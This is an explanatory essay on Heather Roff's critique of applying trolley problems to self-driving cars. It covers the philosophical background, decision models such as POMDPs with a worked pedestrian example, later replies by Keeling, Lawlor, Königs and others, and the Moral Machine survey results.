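# Heather Roff's critique of trolley problems for self-driving cars

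## What was Roff's essay, and which debate did it enter?

The Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published Heather Roff's essay *The folly of trolleys* on 17 December 2018. Journalists, psychologists and some philosophers had spent several years asking whom a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid hitting someone. They usually borrowed the question from a philosophical puzzle about a runaway trolley, or tram. Roff, a political theorist, thought this was a mistake because the puzzle gives a false picture of how self-driving cars make decisions and draws attention away from more important choices about how the cars are designed and where they will drive.

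### Switch and Bridge

Roff introduces the trolley problem through two cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and an observer can flip a switch that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one workman. In Bridge, there is no sidetrack, and the observer is crossing a bridge above the line. The observer can save the five only by pushing a very large person, whose body will stop the trolley, off the bridge. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet most people who consider them think it permissible to flip the switch and wrong to push.

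The trolley problem is the task of explaining that difference. Neither case is much of a puzzle alone, and someone who judges actions only by their results has nothing to explain, since five lives outweigh one in both. The difficulty is for people who accept both verdicts, because something besides the number of deaths must then matter morally. Roff's summary blurs this slightly by attributing the verdict on Switch to most philosophers and the verdict on Bridge to "others (including most laypeople)", as though two camps disagreed. Usually the same person holds both judgments and has trouble reconciling them.

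The British philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion in 1967, in a paper about abortion. Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, that Foot compared two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five men and towards one. In the other, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Foot explained why the driver should steer, even though the judge's plan appals us, by arguing that the duty not to harm people is normally stricter than the duty to help them. The judge would break the stricter duty to meet the weaker one, whereas the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible.

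Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem* (*Yale Law Journal*), found a gap in this answer. In her version, which Roff also uses, the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. If killing one person were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it.

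Thomson then considered whether the wrong lies in using someone. Her test asks whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. She applied it to a surgeon who cuts up a healthy man for his organs, but it also separates Switch from Bridge, because the bystander at the switch doesn't need the lone workman, while the person on the bridge needs the large body to stop the trolley. She then gave a counterexample in which the sidetrack loops back to the main line and the lone workman is heavy enough to stop the trolley before it reaches the five from the other side. The bystander now needs the workman, but Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made turning the trolley wrong. Lillehammer notes that in later work she changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch at all.

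Foot and Thomson used trolley cases to find out which details matter morally, not to give practical guidance. They changed one detail at a time and stipulated everything else, including that each choice would certainly have the result described.

### From trolleys to cars

People who applied the puzzle to cars usually kept one case and dropped the comparison. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, gave a well-known example, which he called the tunnel problem, in *An ethical dilemma*, a June 2014 article on the robotics website Robohub. You are travelling in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. According to Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*, the thought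 experiment attracted hundreds of thousands of readers and commenters online.

Millar asked two questions about it, how the car should react and who should decide, and was more interested in the second. He argued that the choice resembles an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and that doctors leave such decisions to the patient because imposing an answer would be paternalistic. Designers who chose one outcome for every buyer would be paternalistic in the same way. He therefore wanted cars to follow their occupants' wishes when the moral stakes are high enough, though he granted that no designer could ask for a preference about every possible crash.

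Millar described his tunnel problem as "a sort of modified trolley problem", but it differs considerably from Switch and Bridge. It sets one life against one, so counting deaths can't decide between them. One of the two people at risk is the passenger, whereas the observer in Switch and Bridge is safe. Most importantly, the tunnel problem is a single case, so its reader has to supply a verdict rather than find the reason for the two verdicts that readers of Switch and Bridge generally already have.

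Himmelreich (2018) marks this difference with two terms in *Never Mind the Trolley*. A trolley case is a single dilemma in which a collision is unavoidable, an agent can choose who suffers the harm, and the result of each action is certain. The trolley problem is the question that arises from comparing such cases. Most of the public argument about cars concerned trolley cases, as does most of Roff's essay, although she writes "the Trolley Problem" throughout. This limits the scope of her objections, because someone could accept that trolley cases are a bad model of driving and still want to know why pushing is worse than flipping a switch.

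Newspapers took up the comparison between self-driving car crashes and the trolley problem around 2015, according to Nyholm (2023) in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The *Washington Post* ran a headline that year about driverless cars "colliding with the creepy trolley problem". Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to write about self-driving cars, suggested that the dilemma might now occur in the real world. A team of psychologists and behavioural economists built the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Car and technology companies complained that such crashes were very unlikely and that talk of them was stifling innovation.

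Meanwhile, real accidents looked rather different from trolley problems. In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode drove into a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the man in the car. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Roff does not discuss Herzberg's death. She consulted her online sources between November 2017 and January 2018, so she had probably drafted much of the essay before it happened.

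### Roff and her thesis

Roff came to the subject from the ethics of war. She earned her doctorate in political science from the University of Colorado at Boulder in 2010, with political theory as her main field. Her curriculum vitae lists a book on Kant and humanitarian intervention and several articles on lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2015 she spoke as an expert on these weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. She was a senior research scientist on the Ethics & Society team of the AI company DeepMind from 2017 to 2018. In 2018 she joined the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as a senior research analyst. Her nonresident fellowship in foreign policy at Brookings, from 2018 to 2019, overlapped with that job.

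Roff argues that trolley cases misdescribe how a self-driving car decides what to do, and that preoccupation with them distracts people from more important ethical questions. She presents the second claim as following from the first, but an unrealistic example can still draw attention to something important. The second claim could also be true without the first, since even a realistic example can take up too much of a debate.

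Roff also states her thesis at different strengths. In the introduction, she says bringing up the trolley problem is like "a death knell of any serious conversation" about the ethics of self-driving cars, and in the conclusion she calls applying it to them "a fallacy". In between, she grants that thinking through trolley-like cases has some value, and objects to the idea that they cover all the ethics of the subject, which hardly anyone would defend. The stronger claims are the ones that need an argument, and she makes it in three parts.

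The first part explains how the car decides. Its sensors have a limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene has changed by the time the computer processes the readings. The car therefore has to act on probabilities, and then act again a moment later. Roff expects its designers to use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when the situation is only partly known. She admits in a footnote that engineers have many other techniques and that she is simplifying to concentrate on a classic one.

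In the second part, Roff contrasts this picture with a trolley case, which assumes that someone makes a single choice and knows for certain what will follow. It also assumes that this person is a moral agent, able to understand moral reasons and be held responsible, which a car is not. Roff adds that training cannot teach a car the right answer to a dilemma unless people have first settled what that answer is. Her main opponent here is Lin, whom she thanks in her acknowledgements. He had defended trolley cases as a way to test assumptions about how cars should handle unavoidable crashes.

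In the third part, Roff discusses what people should ask instead. She thinks it would be absurd to place a moral obligation not to kill anyone on a car, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. She wants them to publish those objectives and the tradeoffs between them, and she plays on the technical term "value function", a measure of a system's expected future reward, to ask whose values the software will serve. She then considers issues beyond what happens on the road. One of her examples is grocery delivery by self-driving car, which may do little for poor neighbourhoods that have no supermarket.

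### Earlier critics

Others had already attacked the comparison between cars and trolleys. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, opened *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) with a tunnel case much like Millar's, but he proposed that a car should multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and compare its options on that basis. This approach brings ethics into ordinary decisions, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian.

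In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Nyholm and Smids, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, listed three ways in which the trolley analogy fails. They pointed out that many people plan a car's responses in advance, whereas one person in a trolley case decides on the spot. They added that trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, as well as risk. Himmelreich, then at Stanford, argued in May 2018 for studying mundane traffic. He said that how a car approaches a crosswalk with poor visibility is an ethical matter because every car that runs the software will repeat the same behaviour at every crosswalk.

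Roff cites none of these papers, though they cover much of the same ground. Like her, they all object to the assumption of certainty. Two years before Roff proposed questioning a car's engineers, Nyholm and Smids had attributed the morally important decision to the people who plan its programming. Himmelreich's paper overlaps with her essay even more closely. He observed that trolley cases suit a machine that follows explicit principles better than one that learns its behaviour, and he discussed how to balance safety against traffic flow, the environment and the design of cities. His paper appeared online four months after Roff last recorded consulting a source, so she may well have reached these points independently, but they were not new when Brookings published her essay.

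The earlier critics were also less critical of trolley cases. Goodall kept them as a way to test proposed rules. In one such case, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car instructed to maximise safety would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and many people would find that unfair. The example is as artificial as any other trolley problem, but it exposes a fault in a rule that sounds unobjectionable. Roff leaves less room for this use by speaking of a fallacy, though her concession that such cases have value allows some of it.

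Roff's own contribution is to begin with one specific mathematical model and try to derive the rest of her argument from it. Goodall, by contrast, borrowed his method from the management of large hazards such as nuclear reactors, Nyholm and Smids compared two kinds of decision, and Himmelreich wrote about learning systems in general terms. In Roff's model, the car chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. Somebody has to define that reward, and in doing so decides what the car will give up and for what. This leads Roff to ask what a society wants from self-driving cars, including how they would affect shops, streets and the people who live nearby. Her argument depends heavily on the model. If self-driving cars do not work as she describes, or if the model can represent a trolley case after all, her claim that trolley problems misdescribe the car loses its support, whether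 or not her social questions still matter.

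## How does a self-driving car decide, and does a trolley case describe it?

### States, beliefs and policies

A car approaching a crossing cannot detect everything that matters. A parked van may hide a child, and no sensor can show whether the adult at the kerb intends to cross. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) are meant for conditions like these, and Roff draws on Spaan's 2012 textbook chapter of the same name.

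The model has a set of states, which are the ways the world might be, and a set of actions. Each action leads to a new state with some probability. The car can't observe the state directly. It receives an observation, such as a camera reading, and the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. A reward is a number assigned to the immediate result of an action, and a cost is a negative reward.

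The car can rarely determine which state it is in from one reading, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. When a new observation arrives, the car revises the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The car could instead store every reading and action, but that record would grow without limit, and Spaan points out that a car with its whole history in memory could do no better than one with only the belief.

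A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. Roff says this too, but adds that in mathematical terms it is really a "continuous set of probability distributions" covering every state. That phrase describes all the beliefs the car could have, which are the inputs to a policy. Spaan calls a policy a function over that set, but Roff leaves out the function. She also uses "policy" for a single decision, in an example about whether to take a nap before finishing a paper. Taking the nap is an action, while a policy would also cover what she should do if she were less tired or if the paper were due in a month. Confusing the two matters because a car's designers have to choose a policy, and a trolley case is about one action.

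The value function gives the total future reward that the car can expect from each belief if it follows a given policy:

V(b) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here b is the current belief, R₀ is the reward at this step, and R₁ is the reward at the next. E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. An optimal policy makes this value as high as possible.

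Roff also conflates revising beliefs with learning a policy, which are separate processes in a POMDP. She writes that a system needs many experiences "to build robust beliefs", but a car that already has the model's probabilities can revise its belief instantly, without training. Training is one way to find a good policy, and Spaan describes others that calculate a policy directly from the model. A car could therefore use a POMDP without reinforcement learning. Roff considers something like this in a footnote, where she grants that experts could specify the model but expects the result to be brittle in new circumstances.

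### A pedestrian at the kerb

In an example with invented numbers, a car is approaching a pedestrian, and its initial belief that the pedestrian will step out is 0.2. The car then detects the person leaning forward. People who are about to step out lean like this 70% of the time, and people who are going to stay put do so 20% of the time. Out of 100 such pedestrians, 20 will step out, and 14 of those lean. The other 80 will stay put, and 16 of those lean. So 14 of the 30 who lean will step out, and the car's belief rises from 0.2 to about 0.47.

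The car can keep its speed, brake hard or ease off. If it keeps its speed and the person steps out, the penalty is 100. Braking hard has a penalty of 10 whatever the person does, because it jolts the passengers and a car behind may run into them. Easing off has a penalty of 1 for the delay, but it gives the car time for a second look, which in this example is always accurate. If the second look shows that the person is stepping out, the car stops gently, which adds a penalty of 3. If the car kept its speed, the second look would come too late.

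| Action | Cost if the person steps out | Cost if not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ease off, then look again | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |

Easing off is easily the best choice, partly because it gives the car a second look. A car that eased off and then stopped gently every time would incur a penalty of 4, so the extra information lowers the penalty by 1.6 on average. A trolley case would leave out this option. It would offer two drastic actions, such as carrying on or swerving into a wall, and stipulate the outcome of each.

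*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, uses a POMDP to model a pedestrian who may be standing behind an obstacle. The hidden state includes whether anyone is there and the person's position, speed and traits such as aggressiveness.

### Roff's mismatches

The pedestrian example differs from a trolley case in two of the ways Roff lists, since the car decides more than once and works from probabilities. The first difference explains more of why a trolley case leaves out the good option. Even a car that was certain the pedestrian would step out could ease off and then stop gently for 4, which is still better than braking hard for 10. A trolley case lacks this option because its writer allows only two actions and nothing afterwards.

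A POMDP can still represent a trolley case. If the car assigns a probability of 1 to a single state, and has two actions and one step left, it faces a choice between two known outcomes. Roff's model therefore allows such a choice, but only under special conditions. Some philosophers doubt that these conditions ever arise. Nyholm reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that a car in working order should brake very hard when someone is within its stopping distance, because veering off is never safer.

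The last mismatch Roff sees between trolley cases and self-driving cars is that a car is not a moral agent, because it is not self-aware and cannot weigh goods that have no common measure. But this objection works only if the car itself has to answer the moral question in a trolley case. Lin puts that question to the designers, who are moral agents. He argues that they have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility than someone who must react in a second. Roff replies that a learning system acts far from its developers, in situations they could not foresee, and leaves them with "mediated and distanced (if any) responsibility". That view fits poorly with her own wish to question the engineers who chose the car's objectives.

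Roff quotes a 2012 list by the legal scholar Barbara Fried to show how much trolley cases take for granted. In the usual case, the actor is an individual rather than an institution and knows the consequences of each choice in advance. The potential victims are generally identifiable people close by, and the link between act and harm is fairly direct. The actor decides once, and readers do not consider what would happen if the same principle governed many cases.

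Roff goes too far in claiming that a self-driving car's situation fits none of the assumptions in trolley-like cases. A pedestrian in front of a car is close by, and a collision would injure them directly. Fried's list supports Roff's claim much better if the company that writes the software makes the decision. A company is an institution that cannot know who will be hurt, and it chooses for every car in the fleet at once, a point that Nyholm and Smids, and also Himmelreich, had already made against the analogy.

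### How the cars plan in 2025 and 2026

Roff calls the POMDP "the most likely mathematical model an autonomous vehicle will use", though she admits in her first footnote that she is simplifying. One of her examples is a 2015 system that used POMDPs to determine when to pass a slower vehicle and how to merge.

The companies with cars on the road mostly describe something other than a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve vehicles all run models trained end to end, meaning that engineers train the whole path from sensor data to driving plan as one system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for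 the car. Waymo trains smaller copies of this model to run in the car. Its description mentions reinforcement learning in simulation, but not POMDPs.

In research on end-to-end planners, reinforcement learning has a smaller role than Roff gave it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that most of these planners first learn to imitate expert drivers. Imitation alone is unreliable because small errors add up and the training data contain few examples of recovery, so a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane may end up off the road. Developers therefore refine the planner afterwards. They may use rewards, a stronger model as a teacher or comparisons between pairs of manoeuvres, or they may have the car score several candidate paths as it drives and take the best.

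*TerraTransfer++* (2026), from the company Applied Intuition, is closer to what Roff describes. Its first planner learned by driving among copies of itself in a simple simulator, with a basic reward for good driving and no human examples. The developers then used it to teach planners that work from camera images. One of these scored 59.4 on a hard benchmark, compared with 57.1 for the best earlier method.

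Researchers also still use POMDPs. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at the carmaker Li Auto, models driving as a POMDP and presents a planner that runs in 14 milliseconds. The planner draws 64 possible futures from a learned predictor of other road users' movements and compares nine manoeuvres across them. In simulation, on the hardest scenes and with other vehicles reacting to the car, it scored 84 against 69 for the best purely learned planner. Roff had warned that POMDPs demand so much computation that engineers have to approximate. This planner's speed depends on the approximation that all uncertainty disappears after the first action, much like the perfect second look in the pedestrian example. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot fully capture actions meant to gather information.

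Roff's claim has not held up well as a forecast about commercial fleets, but the mismatches she describes depend on it less than she suggests. An end-to-end planner also acts, receives new readings and acts again, and it is no more a moral agent than a POMDP planner is. Its sensors have the same blind spots whether or not the software calculates a probability for what lies behind a van. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows what can happen when a planner has nothing like a belief. In one scene, another vehicle completely hid a road user. The planner SparseDrive dropped the hidden road user and plotted a course across the road user's future path, while BeyondSight kept a hypothesis about where the road user was and left more room.

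A self-driving car need not compare actions by a reward that somebody wrote down. A planner that learned by imitation has picked up some of its priorities from the drivers it copied, and engineers may never have stated those priorities. They may still have written explicit rules for other parts of the same car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system, which the company calls non-negotiable, that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the separate system shows that a car can learn to drive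 and still obey explicit rules.

Roff also describes a car that keeps improving its policy from feedback on the road. At Waymo, however, software flags poor driving across the fleet, engineers use better alternatives as training data, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release. People at the company therefore approve each version of the policy, which weakens Roff's suggestion that they are only distantly responsible for what it does.

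### Why use an unrealistic case?

In a 2017 defence of trolley cases that Roff quotes, Lin calls them intuition pumps, meaning stories that bring out what people already think. A good one isolates an assumption and tests it, for instance that numbers matter, or that killing is worse than letting die. His defence does not depend on the cases resembling ordinary driving. He made a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016), where he granted that people hate the trolley example "because it's so fake".

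In *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he recommends the puzzle as a teaching tool for engineers but warns that its fame and whimsical tone can keep people from considering other dilemmas, a danger that also worries Roff.

Roff accepts that philosophers design trolley cases to isolate intuitions, but replies that a tool made for one purpose may not suit another. She then argues that the cases achieve little because any moral theory already settles them. If cars must respect rights, they may not kill anyone, whatever the numbers. If killing is justified as the lesser evil, or if only consequences count, the car should save the five. This argument doesn't answer Lin, who wants to know which of these theories to accept. She also misdescribes rights-based theories, since many people who believe in rights still think it permissible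 to flip the switch.

Keeling (2019) gave the most developed defence of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. The paper appeared less than three months after Roff's essay and does not mention it. Keeling was answering Goodall, Nyholm and Smids, and Himmelreich, but much of his argument also applies to Roff.

Keeling answers the complaint that trolley cases will never happen with a comparison from physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases accurately. Similarly, a trolley case may show how one feature of an action affects whether it is permissible, and that feature may matter in messier situations too. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could ram the motorcyclist,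 killing one person and saving the crowd, or it could brake and let the skid continue. He thinks braking is permissible. If so, harm cannot be all that matters, and it also matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

The comparison with gases is weaker than it looks because nobody can measure permissibility the way physicists measure a real gas to find out where the law fails. Keeling puts the burden of proof on his opponents, who he says should assume that a feature carries over to real traffic unless they have good reason to think it works very differently there.

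Keeling's reply about risk bears more directly on Roff's model. On the standard theory of decisions under risk, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how good or bad it is) by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with the utilities. Uncertainty makes the total harder to calculate, but someone still has to choose the utilities. In the pedestrian example, somebody had to set the penalty for hitting the person at 100. Roff's POMDP also needs a penalty for swerving and killing a bystander who was never in the car's way, and thinking about Switch and Bridge is a reasonable way to start deciding whether the two should be equal. Lin made a related point in *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, from Stanford CIS: a machine that plays Go has a clear goal, whereas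 in ethics people disagree about whether the goal is to save the most lives or to avoid responsibility for killing.

A trolley case gives only part of the answer, however. Suppose the designers conclude from it that killing the bystander is worse, and that swerving carries a 10% chance of doing so. If they assign the bystander's death a penalty of 110, swerving has an average penalty of 11, far less than the 46.7 for keeping speed. If they assign it 500, the average for swerving is 50, and keeping speed is better. Both penalties are consistent with the verdict that the bystander's death is worse. A series of cases with different numbers of victims might narrow the range, but Keeling accepts that how to reason about utilities under risk is a further problem.

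Keeling makes his largest concession on how cars work. Some philosophers had proposed algorithms for choosing whom to hit, such as Derek Leben's, which would pick the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Keeling agrees that such algorithms rely on knowledge a car will not have and on explicit rules that learned software does not follow, and he calls this objection decisive. But he distinguishes a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action is right. A utilitarian can believe that the best action is the one with the best results and still advise people to be kind and grateful instead of calculating. Trolley cases can likewise help people judge what a car does even if nothing in its software resembles a trolley case.

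Given this distinction, Roff and Keeling can both be right about a good deal. The mismatches Roff identifies show that trolley cases do not describe the car's decision procedure, but Keeling's argument does not depend on their doing so. He wants philosophers to bring principles to engineers as part of value-sensitive design, a method of identifying the human values a technology affects and building them into technical choices. His example is Frances Kamm's principle that a death is allowed when it is part of the same event that saves more people, as in Switch, but not when it is merely a means of saving them, as in Bridge. He does not show how an engineer would use this principle, and it has no obvious application to the pedestrian at the kerb, where nobody's death would save anyone.

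Keeling replies last to Himmelreich's argument that, because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise rather than a philosopher's verdict. Keeling agrees that the rules for cars need broad public acceptance, but denies that this is enough. Laws against murder and theft rest partly on moral arguments and are widely accepted. And if a society agreed on an immoral rule for its cars, there would still be a moral reason to reject it.

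## Can training data or public opinion supply the right answer?

### Learning from crashes

Roff thinks engineers could not teach a car to handle a trolley case. They would have to invent many versions of the dilemma and run the car through them "hundreds, maybe thousands, of times". They would also have to tell it which outcomes are right, because training only finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Philosophers have argued for over 2,000 years without agreeing on a moral code, so Roff doubts that engineers could find the answers.

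To show how many mistakes this kind of learning takes, Roff describes a drone at Carnegie Mellon University. Instead of training it in simulation, its developers let it crash more than 11,500 times as it learned to navigate, which nobody would let a car do among pedestrians.

Roff grants that developers can simulate crashes, so the number of mistakes is not the main obstacle. The drone example is more useful for her point about right answers, because any collision showed that the flight had gone wrong without anyone having to settle a moral dispute. In a trolley case, every option ends with someone's death, so developers can't tell from a collision whether the car chose badly.

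Roff overstates how many answers the engineers need, however. They could avoid labeling every episode by setting a penalty for each death and letting a simulator generate the cases, or by writing a rule outside the learned planner, as Waymo does for traffic laws. Somebody still has to choose the penalty or the rule, and Roff is right that the choice can't come from training. But disagreement among philosophers doesn't excuse the designers from choosing, because a car with no training for unavoidable crashes will still do something in one.

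### Two programmers

The philosophers Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), also draw on machine learning to criticise "Trolley Optimism", the view that designers should work out the right verdict on a trolley case and make the car follow it in a similar crash. They are not persuaded by the common objection that trolley cases leave out risk or legal liability, since philosophers can add these, for instance by imagining a switch with only an 80% chance of working. Their main objection is that designers can't set a car's behaviour in one kind of crash separately, because the training that produces it also affects how the car drives the rest of the time.

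They imagine two programmers on the same team who disagree about how much training data to devote to unavoidable crashes. The first would use none, because such crashes are rare and the team should prepare the car for likely situations. The second replies that doing the right thing in a crash matters a great deal, however rare crashes are. The first points out that the extra crash data could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even lead it into more crashes.

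A hypothetical example shows how the first programmer could save more lives. Suppose that, over a very long distance, a car with no crash training kills 100 people in ordinary driving. It also meets two trolley-like dilemmas and kills five people in each, for a total of 110. Over the same distance, a car with crash training kills only one person in each dilemma, but it is slightly worse at ordinary driving and kills 112 people that way, for a total of 114. Programmers who want to save as many lives as possible should choose the first car, even though it kills five people instead of one in each dilemma.

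A trolley case could still have influenced that choice. Thinking about Switch may have persuaded both programmers to save as many lives as possible, a principle they then applied to the whole training programme rather than to a single crash. Basl and Behrends therefore agree with Roff that designers should not train a car on trolley verdicts, but they still use trolley cases to test the principles that designers follow. Their example depends on a tradeoff that they imagine but do not measure. If a team could add crash training without making the car's other driving worse, the same principle would favour adding it, and copying the verdict would look sensible again.

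### Do moral theories leave anything to explain?

Roff claims that every moral theory already settles trolley cases, which would leave the cases nothing to test. She is right about consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, but people who believe in rights often permit Switch and forbid Bridge. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, goes back to the passage in which Thomson named the trolley problem. Thomson asked why a bystander may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not kill a healthy young man and use his organs to save five patients. Anyone who thought rights forbade all killing would condemn the bystander too and have nothing to explain. Thomson's question is for people who think the surgeon would violate the young man's rights, yet would let the bystander turn the trolley. Telling them to respect rights doesn't answer it. People who think killing can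 be justified as the lesser evil must also explain why saving five justifies killing one in Switch but not in Bridge.

Lawlor calls this way of comparing cases "contrast and explain" and likens it to a laboratory experiment, which need not resemble the world outside. He thinks critics who complain that trolley cases differ from traffic have mistaken the cases for models of traffic, when the method uses those differences.

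Lawlor applies the method to cars with a case about seven adults waiting to cross a road. One runs across the near lane, out of the path of an approaching car. Five follow too late, and the car cannot stop in time. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve into the other lane and hit the first runner, or swerve onto the pavement and hit the person who waited. Lawlor compares this with a trolley that is heading for five people and can turn onto either of two sidetracks, with one person on each. Nobody has a reason to prefer one sidetrack to the other, but driving onto the pavement seems clearly worse than swerving into the other lane.

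Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a safe space, where people should be able to count on cars not hitting them. He argues that the first runner also had a right to be where she was, so the car should stay in its lane and brake. In general, he thinks a car should not swerve if doing so exposes someone in a safe space to more than a negligible risk, and he considers even a 1% chance of death far too high. He prefers this rule to one that blames people for running into the road, because a car could hardly tell a reckless pedestrian from one blown off the pavement by a gust of wind.

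An engineer could use Lawlor's rule more easily than Kamm's principle, because the rule depends on where people are, not on whether a death is a means of saving others. Lawlor reached it partly by comparing a car with a trolley, which counts against Roff's view that the comparison only distracts. But he goes too far when he says that critics are attacking a method nobody defends, because Basl and Behrends list several writers who want cars to copy trolley verdicts.

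### Are intuitions reliable data?

Roff also argues that people's intuitions about dilemmas would make poor training data, because people are inconsistent. Her evidence is two puzzles about gambling. In the usual version of one, the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so nobody who maximises expected utility can hold both preferences.

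The Ellsberg paradox concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely.

These results give Roff little support. They concern gambles, whereas a trolley case stipulates every outcome, so people have no probabilities to mishandle. If anything, the paradoxes are a bigger problem for the risky decisions that Roff thinks cars actually face, because people might give inconsistent answers about how much risk a car should impose on others. Roff also undercuts her argument in a footnote, where she resists the objection that expected utility theory says how people should choose rather than how they do. If the theory only describes how people choose,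 the paradoxes show that the theory is wrong, not that people's judgment is unreliable.

The trolley problem itself provides better evidence for her conclusion. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, treats the problem as a paradox because the usual verdicts on Switch and Bridge conflict with the impression that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Most philosophers have tried to find one, but Königs thinks they have failed and that people should instead distrust their intuitions about the cases.

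Königs takes his most striking example from the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people think it is wrong to push the large person off the bridge, but a majority think it is permissible to flip a switch that drops the same person through a trapdoor. Königs can hardly imagine a moral reason for treating the two cases differently. He infers that intuitions about car crashes are probably unreliable too, because the crashes resemble trolley cases. He also thinks that making the cases more realistic would not help, since people are notoriously bad at reasoning about risk.

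Königs rejects Roff's claim that there is no problem to solve, but shares her doubts about using intuitions as data. He would start from more general judgments, such as that drivers should not shift risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. He considers the objection that people form general judgments by thinking about cases. If they do, discarding the cases would also weaken the general judgments he wants to keep.

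### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, collected people's intuitions about car crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, and the paper's manuscript reported more than 2.3 million participants.

Visitors judged dilemmas in sets of 13, clicking on the outcome they preferred in each. In one example, a car's brakes have failed, and it will either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

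For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed the probability that visitors would spare a character, averaged over the other factors. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so in a direct choice between the two, visitors spared the young about three times in four. This average does not show whether three-quarters of visitors always spared the young or most visitors sometimes did. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

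The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Its respondents had a stronger preference for sparing the young and women, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries more strongly favoured people of higher status.

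Awad and colleagues compared the results with rules that a German government commission had proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as most visitors did, but prohibited choosing between victims by age. The researchers did not tell policymakers to side with the public, but warned that a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child. They also cautioned against treating the data as "the final word", because visitors had chosen to take part and did not necessarily represent their countries. Elsewhere, however, they called the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for universal machine ethics, and hoped that a community could decide what is right and make machines "unerringly follow" its preferences.

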